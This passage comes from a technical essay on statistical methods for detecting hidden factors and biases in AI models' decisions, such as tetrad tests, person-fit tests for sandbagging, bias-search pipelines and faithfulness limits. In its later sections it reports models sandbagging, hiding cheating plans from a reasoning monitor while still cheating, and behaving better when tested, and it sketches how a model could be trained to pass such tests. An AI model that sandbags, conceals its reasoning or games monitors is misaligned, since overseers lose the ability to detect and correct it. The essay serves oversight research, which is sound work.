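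An overseer checking a concept set should also leave out the filters that remove reasons the model states. In the hiring task, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 findings, but the researchers excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of the relevant responses. That makes sense in a search for unstated reasons, but a factor can be missing from the overseer's list whether or not the model mentions it. The filter also counts a concept as cited when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this with applicants' backgrounds, which may be one reason it appeared to have few hidden biases.

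### What a successful edit shows

An edit that changes a decision may do so through something other than the factor the overseer meant to test. In one casual loan application, the applicant wanted money to "take a nice vacation, just relax". In the formal version, the vacation would allow "my family and me to recharge". Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but the edit had changed the stated purpose as well as the tone. The check for such problems had already removed 42% of the proposed concepts, but it evidently misses some cases.

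A concept can also have two meanings even when the edit is clean. Adding "fluent in Spanish" to a résumé may make the applicant seem more skilled, or more likely to be Hispanic. To separate these, the researchers tried four languages on 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German made little difference, which suggests that ethnicity plays a part. But none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models tested didn't include QwQ-32B, where the researchers had found the bias.

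An overseer can also check whether a proposed factor is strong enough to explain the alarm. In the essay example, length affects each mark with strength 0.5, which leaves a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, between the marks when structure is fixed. Making essays longer by one standard deviation should therefore raise both marks by half a standard deviation. If it raises each by only 0.2, length accounts for only 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, of the 0.25. Holding length fixed as well would lower the correlation between the marks only from 0.39 to 0.35. Length would still influence the marks, but something else would be causing most of the alarm.

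This calculation assumes that effects are linear and that an edited essay resembles a naturally long one. If the overseer adds length by repeating sentences, the model may penalise the repetition, which would mask its preference for long essays.

### Starting from a judge's mistakes

A proposer might make better guesses if it could see where the tested model goes wrong. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to search for biases in AI judges that choose the better of two answers. The search starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers. A second model, the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to appeal to one of these biases, and the judge compares them with the right answers. When the judge chooses a wrong answer, it explains its choice and then expands on the explanation. The teacher reads the explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.

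To test a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in another set of comparisons so that they appeal to that bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the bias is added to the list and the search continues, for up to four rounds.

Lai and colleagues tested seven small open-weight judges and confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text exactly. Rewriting answers to appeal to the confirmed biases raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

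The standard for confirming a bias is too lenient, because any increase in the error rate counts. If rewriting had no effect, the error rate would still rise by chance for about half of the proposed biases. The judge with the most confirmed biases was also the weakest, with an original error rate of 48.6%, which is close to guessing. Averaging only the biases that passed also exaggerates the increase. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses a paired test and corrects for multiple tests, which would be a considerable improvement.

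Length may also explain much of the effect. For one judge, the rewritten answers were about a third longer, and the error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to the original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length was not the main reason for the increase, since answers rewritten only to be longer had an error rate of 24.6% after the same cut. But shortening an answer can also remove whatever made it persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from length.

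There is better evidence that the biases are not limited to small judges. Lai and colleagues used ten biases from the smallest judge to build a harder test of 1,178 comparisons, keeping only comparisons that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had got wrong because of those biases. Four of five other strong models did no better than chance on it.

### Choosing from a learned list

Sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of patterns from a model's activations, are another source of candidates. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. Simple classifiers are often better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a given concept, and prompting is better at making a model express one. But both methods require someone to specify the concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can provide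 a list to choose from.

To find out what makes people click on news headlines, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on headline embeddings, picked out the patterns that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. These hypotheses held up more often than those from other methods, including asking a language model directly. The researchers could then label the headlines for each described concept and check, without the autoencoder, whether the concept still predicted clicks. An unreliable pattern does less harm here than when an overseer uses the pattern's strength as a concept score.

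Peng and colleagues propose using the same method to find which properties affect AI models' decisions. The overseer would replace clicks with the model's marks, or with the part of the marks that the listed concepts don't explain. This search depends less on a proposer's imagination, but it can only find concepts that the autoencoder has learned. It also shows only that a pattern predicts the marks, so the overseer would still need edits to show that the pattern affects them.

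An overseer with access to the model's activations could change a pattern directly instead of editing the input. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". A pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) follows the same order for images. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in an image model, then names each pattern with a word from a large vocabulary and builds a concept bottleneck model from the named patterns.

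### Combining alarms with guesses

Constraint tests and searches based on guesses miss different things. Tetrad tests can't detect a bias that affects only one mark, or one that affects every mark in proportion to quality. An edit could reveal either bias if someone thought to try it. A leftover correlation can reveal a factor that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show what that factor is.

An alarm could also reduce the number of essays needed to test the guesses. An overseer who tests 100 concepts needs about 2.4 times as many essays per concept as one who tests a single concept to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect, because testing more concepts requires a stricter threshold. If an alarm led to a few good candidates, the overseer would avoid most of that increase and would not need essays to test the other concepts.

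Combining the methods would require several outputs for each input. The hiring, loan and admissions tasks each produced one yes-or-no decision, so there were no correlations between outputs to check. An overseer could ask the model for separate ratings of factors such as an applicant's income, reliability and credit history, although the model might not use those ratings when it decides.

The proposer would also need to see the right cases, which in the essay example are pairs of essays with the same concept scores but very different values of the unnamed factor. A language model given 20 such pairs would probably identify length as a difference within each pair. The overseer would then measure length in new essays, check whether holding it fixed removes the leftover correlation, and edit essays to confirm the effect.

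The closest existing method is COAT, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*. It looks for the properties of a text or image that explain an outcome, such as a customer's rating of an apple. A language model reads some reviews, proposes factors such as sweetness or size, and writes rules for scoring each factor. A second model scores all the reviews on these factors. A causal discovery algorithm, such as FCI, then finds which factors still help to predict the rating once the others are known.

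COAT next groups the reviews by their scores on those factors and finds the group in which the ratings are hardest to predict. For example, if 95% of the reviews in one group and 50% in another are favourable, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits in the first group and 1 bit in the second. The language model therefore reads reviews from the second group and proposes more factors. The process stops when the set of useful factors no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

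An overseer could replace the customer's rating with an AI model's decision. COAT would then look for missing concepts by showing the proposer the decisions that the current concepts explain worst. But a leftover correlation is more informative than uncertainty about a single decision, so it would be better to choose the essays by their estimated value of the unnamed factor. Liu and colleagues mention the similar possibility of using FCI's signs of a hidden common cause to direct the next round of proposals. Their applications include customer reviews and medical diagnosis. There appears to be no published attempt to go from a failed constraint in an AI model's outputs to a factor confirmed by edits.

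Anyone who tries this must decide how much to leave to the language model. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether two variables may share a hidden cause, and even to estimate that cause's average value. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that feeding such judgments into a causal discovery algorithm undermines its guarantees. COAT's language models propose and score factors but don't decide which ones matter. That division seems right for an overseer too, since testing a bad proposal only wastes time, while misjudging the diagram could hide the factor that the alarm had revealed.

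## How much should an overseer trust an alarm, or its absence?

The person-fit test that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran caught 90% of the models that sandbagged on selected items, but it also flagged 10% of normal models. The probability that a flagged model is sandbagging depends on how common sandbagging is, so it may not be 90%.

Nobody knows what share of models sandbag selectively, but suppose it is 2%. Out of 1,000 models, 20 sandbag and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 normal models. So only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or 15.5%, are sandbagging, and an overseer would have to investigate six or seven alarms to find one real case. Of the 884 models the test doesn't flag, two, or about 0.2%, are sandbagging.

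The absence of an alarm is much less reassuring if the model is more cautious on every item, because the test then catches only 35% of sandbagging cases. The table gives the probability of sandbagging after each test result, for three assumed rates of sandbagging.

| Assumed share | Selective, after an alarm | Selective, after silence | Uniform, after an alarm | Uniform, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
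| 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 47% | 15% |

The error rates are less reliable than they look. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% false-alarm rate as a policy choice about how many normal models an auditor is willing to re-examine needlessly. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer normal models but miss more sandbagging. The detection rate varied with the wording of the instruction to be cautious. The test caught 7 of 10 uniform runs when the instruction appealed to incentives, but only 4 of 21 with the other two wordings.

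A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If that test has the same error rates, a second alarm would raise the probability from 15.5% to 62%. But if the first alarm was false because the model has an odd but harmless pattern of refusals, a similar test will probably give a false alarm too.

Concept lists are often incomplete, so the overseer should probably start from a very different assumption. If 90% of lists omit something that matters to the model, an alarm from a test with the same 90% and 10% rates raises the probability of such an omission only from 90% to 99%. Silence lowers it to 50%. The overseer already had good reason to expect an omitted factor, so it is more useful to learn how strong the factor is and which decisions it affects.

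### Thousands of constraints

An overseer who tests many tetrads at once should expect many false alarms. If the essay-marking model scores every essay on 40 concepts, the scores form 91,390 sets of four, and testing all their tetrads at the 5% level would produce about 9,100 false alarms on average, even if every constraint held.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5%, but a tetrad difference must then be at least 5.1 standard errors from zero to raise an alarm. To keep the same 80% chance of detecting a violation, the overseer needs about 4.6 times as many essays. The length bias that took about 190 essays to detect with a single test would take about 870.

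Testing pairs takes fewer essays, because 40 scores have only 780 correlations. If the overseer fits a one-factor model and tests each pair for a leftover correlation, the threshold is 4.0 standard errors. That takes three times as many essays as testing one pair chosen in advance. A single test of the model's overall fit needs no correction for multiple tests, but it would take about 13 times as many essays to detect an extra link between two scores, because it also picks up chance variation in all the other correlations.

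An overseer who can tolerate a few false alarms can use a method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The overseer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and raises an alarm for that test and every test with a smaller p-value. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of alarms will be false on average. Tetrads that share scores aren't independent, and a version that allows for any kind of dependence would be 12.7 times as strict here.

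Testing on held-out data avoids most of this problem. The overseer can search half the essays by any method, pick the ten most suspicious constraints, and test only those on the other half, where the threshold is 2.8 standard errors. This protects against false alarms caused by chance, but not against wrong assumptions. If marks vary nonlinearly with quality, or if noisy concept scores leave a residual correlation, the same violation will appear in both halves.

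To find out how often that happens, the overseer can plant a factor by training a copy of the model to favour essays that mention cats, leaving cats off the concept list, and seeing whether the procedure raises an alarm. Running the procedure on copies without the preference gives a false alarm rate that includes errors from curvature and bad scoring, which the usual standard errors leave out. If none of 60 such copies sets off an alarm, the rate is probably below 5%. These tests are worthwhile because, as Ni points out, a method that finds the right answer with unlimited data may not measure its own uncertainty reliably.

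### Effects that nearly cancel

A test can fail to raise an alarm because the effects of two omitted factors cancel out. Suppose length affects the marks for argument and originality with strength 0.5 each, as before, and technical vocabulary raises the argument mark with strength 0.5 but lowers the originality mark by the same amount. Length adds 0.25 to the covariance between the marks, and vocabulary subtracts 0.25. The two marks are then uncorrelated among essays with equally good structure, although both factors strongly affect them.

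Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is almost as much of a problem. If the effects of vocabulary are 0.45 and −0.45, the leftover correlation is 0.07. The overseer would need about 1,400 essays to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 50 if length were the only omitted factor.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that no amount of data guarantees protection against an unmeasured common cause hiding a real effect. In their example, smoking affects disease with strength 0.72, while an unmeasured common cause affects smoking with strength 0.9 and disease with strength −0.8. Since 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, the two influences cancel, and smoking and disease are uncorrelated. Assuming faithfulness rules out exact cancellation but not cancellation that is arbitrarily close to exact. So for any sample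 size, there is a faithful model in which the effect is large but the data are practically indistinguishable from data with no effect. They also proved that, for linear models with normal noise, measuring more variables doesn't remove the problem.

Robins and colleagues explain that a Bayesian may be less worried by this worst-case result. Someone who assigns a fixed probability to there being no hidden common cause, and spreads the rest smoothly over possible strengths, will find near-cancellation less and less plausible as data accumulate. But if they assign a very low probability, relative to the sample size, to there being no hidden common cause, the data may never settle the question. An overseer who expects omitted factors is in much the same position.

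Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, estimated how common near-cancellations are. They generated 10,000 random diagrams for each setting, drawing the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1. They looked for correlations that were tiny even though the diagram didn't force them to be zero, including correlations calculated with other variables held fixed. With ten variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly every diagram had such a correlation below 0.1, about 90% had one below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01 requires nearly 80,000 cases.

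Making every arrow strong helped a lot in diagrams with only one route between any two variables. It made hardly any difference when one variable affected many others that all affected a final one, because effects along different routes can cancel however strong each is. An overseer's diagram could easily have this structure, with length affecting several concepts that each affect the mark.

These percentages depend on the assumed strengths of the effects. Uhler and colleagues note that near-cancellation would be more common if most effects were weak, and less common if most were strong. The percentages also overstate the danger for someone who only wants an alarm. Uhler and colleagues counted a diagram as a failure if even one of the correlations they examined was tiny, and ten variables have 11,520 such correlations. That standard is reasonable for drawing the whole diagram correctly, but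 an alarm needs only one violation large enough to detect.

More marks therefore make omitted factors harder to miss. Suppose length and vocabulary are unrelated and together explain half the variance of each of three marks. Their effects can cancel for one pair of marks, but at least one of the three pairs must have a leftover covariance of 0.25 or more. Methods such as FCI lack this protection because they can mistake a weak correlation for none and raise a false alarm.

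### Replies to the faithfulness problem

In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2012, first published in 2003) propose a stronger assumption, which Uhler and colleagues later tested. Every correlation must exceed some fixed size unless the diagram forces it to be zero. Under this assumption, FCI has the guarantee that Robins and colleagues found missing, even with hidden confounders. But in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) accept that the assumption is likely to be false when there are many variables. They propose a weaker one that applies only to sets of three variables that are all linked to one another. They say it is unclear whether this assumption is much more likely to hold, or whether their modified methods are more accurate in practice. Their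 method also assumes no hidden common causes, so it offers an overseer little direct help.

Zhang and Spirtes also propose a more useful approach under a different assumption, which allows arrows to be very weak. Their algorithm returns "no conclusion" when the correlations it relies on are too small. An overseer's test could do the same, instead of treating every absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

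In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) prove that exact violations of faithfulness are exceptional for any diagram, whatever form the relationships take. Every unfaithful model has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a small enough change to a faithful model leaves it faithful. The result extends to models with hidden variables if faithfulness applies only to the observed ones. It doesn't contradict Uhler and colleagues, because a faithful model can still be very close to an unfaithful one.

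Exceptional models can also be common in practice if something keeps producing them. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window lets in cold air but also makes a thermostat turn up the heating, so the room's temperature may not change. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013) argues that evolved systems that maintain an equilibrium are highly likely to violate faithfulness. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, also expects such cases to be widespread, but doesn't think they undermine causal inference.

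Training could have the same effect on an AI model. If a developer penalises any correlation between essay length and the marks the model gives, the model might stop favouring long essays. Or it might keep favouring them but also start marking down repeated words, which are more common in long essays.

### Too few essays

If a small test raises no alarm, that is very weak evidence that there is no hidden factor. With 200 essays and the loadings of the original four-mark example, the tetrad test would detect a second factor with loadings of 0.2 on two marks only about 12% of the time. If the overseer initially put the chance of such a factor at 50%, the absence of an alarm would lower it to 48%. With 2,800 essays, it would lower it to 17%, and with 6,000, to less than 2%.

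An overseer who reports that a test found nothing should also report the weakest factor the test would probably have found, and mention that tetrads can't detect some factors, no matter how many essays there are.

### Models that learn to pass

A model may also adapt to whatever is monitoring it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported penalising a reasoning model whenever its written thoughts revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the plan out and often cheated anyway. Developers and outside testers have also found that models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better when they do.

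There appears to be no published experiment on whether a model can learn to evade tetrad or person-fit tests, but evading them doesn't look difficult. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imagine an auditor who uses public estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination. A developer could use the same estimates to calculate l_z and reward a model for keeping it normal.

A penalty on tetrad differences could also backfire. In the original example, training could bring the tetrad differences to zero by removing the effects of length on both accuracy and originality, which would get rid of the bias. But it could also do so by removing only one of those effects, or by making length affect all four marks in the same proportions as quality does, and either would leave some bias in place.

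If training lowered the detection rate from 90% to 10%, the same as the false alarm rate, neither an alarm nor its absence would change the probability from 2%. An overseer should therefore keep some tests out of training, and give little weight to the absence of an alarm from a test that the developer has trained the model to pass.

### An experiment to measure usefulness

Researchers could measure how well these alarms work by training 100 copies of a model to favour a known property and leaving that property off the concept list. They would train another 100 copies on the same essays for just as long, but without the preference. A second team that doesn't know which copies are which would then run the test with a cutoff fixed in advance.

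People who don't know how the tests work should choose the planted properties, and should vary how strong each one is and how many marks it affects. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, the properties came instead from the procedure's own proposals.

An alarm for a copy without the preference might be correct, because the original model almost certainly already relies on something missing from the list. One solution is to start with a concept bottleneck model that rounds its concept estimates to yes or no, so that it can use only those answers. Another is to pair each copy that has the planted preference with a matched copy without it, and count how often the planted copy has the larger violation.

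To be worth running, the tetrad test should also catch more planted properties than simpler methods that use the same number of essays. The researchers could check the marks against a standard list of suspected properties, such as length and formality, or have a language model suggest properties and edit the essays. They could also measure how well a flexible classifier predicts the marks from the listed concepts.

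One hundred copies of each kind would give useful but rough estimates. If 5 of the 100 matched copies set off an alarm, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Telling a method that detects 80% of planted factors from one that detects 60% would take about 80 planted copies per method, or usually fewer if both methods test the same copies.

Finally, the researchers should train a third group of copies to pass the test while keeping the planted preference. The detection rate for this group would show how much an overseer should trust the absence of an alarm when a developer has a reason to avoid alarms, or when training rewards avoiding them.
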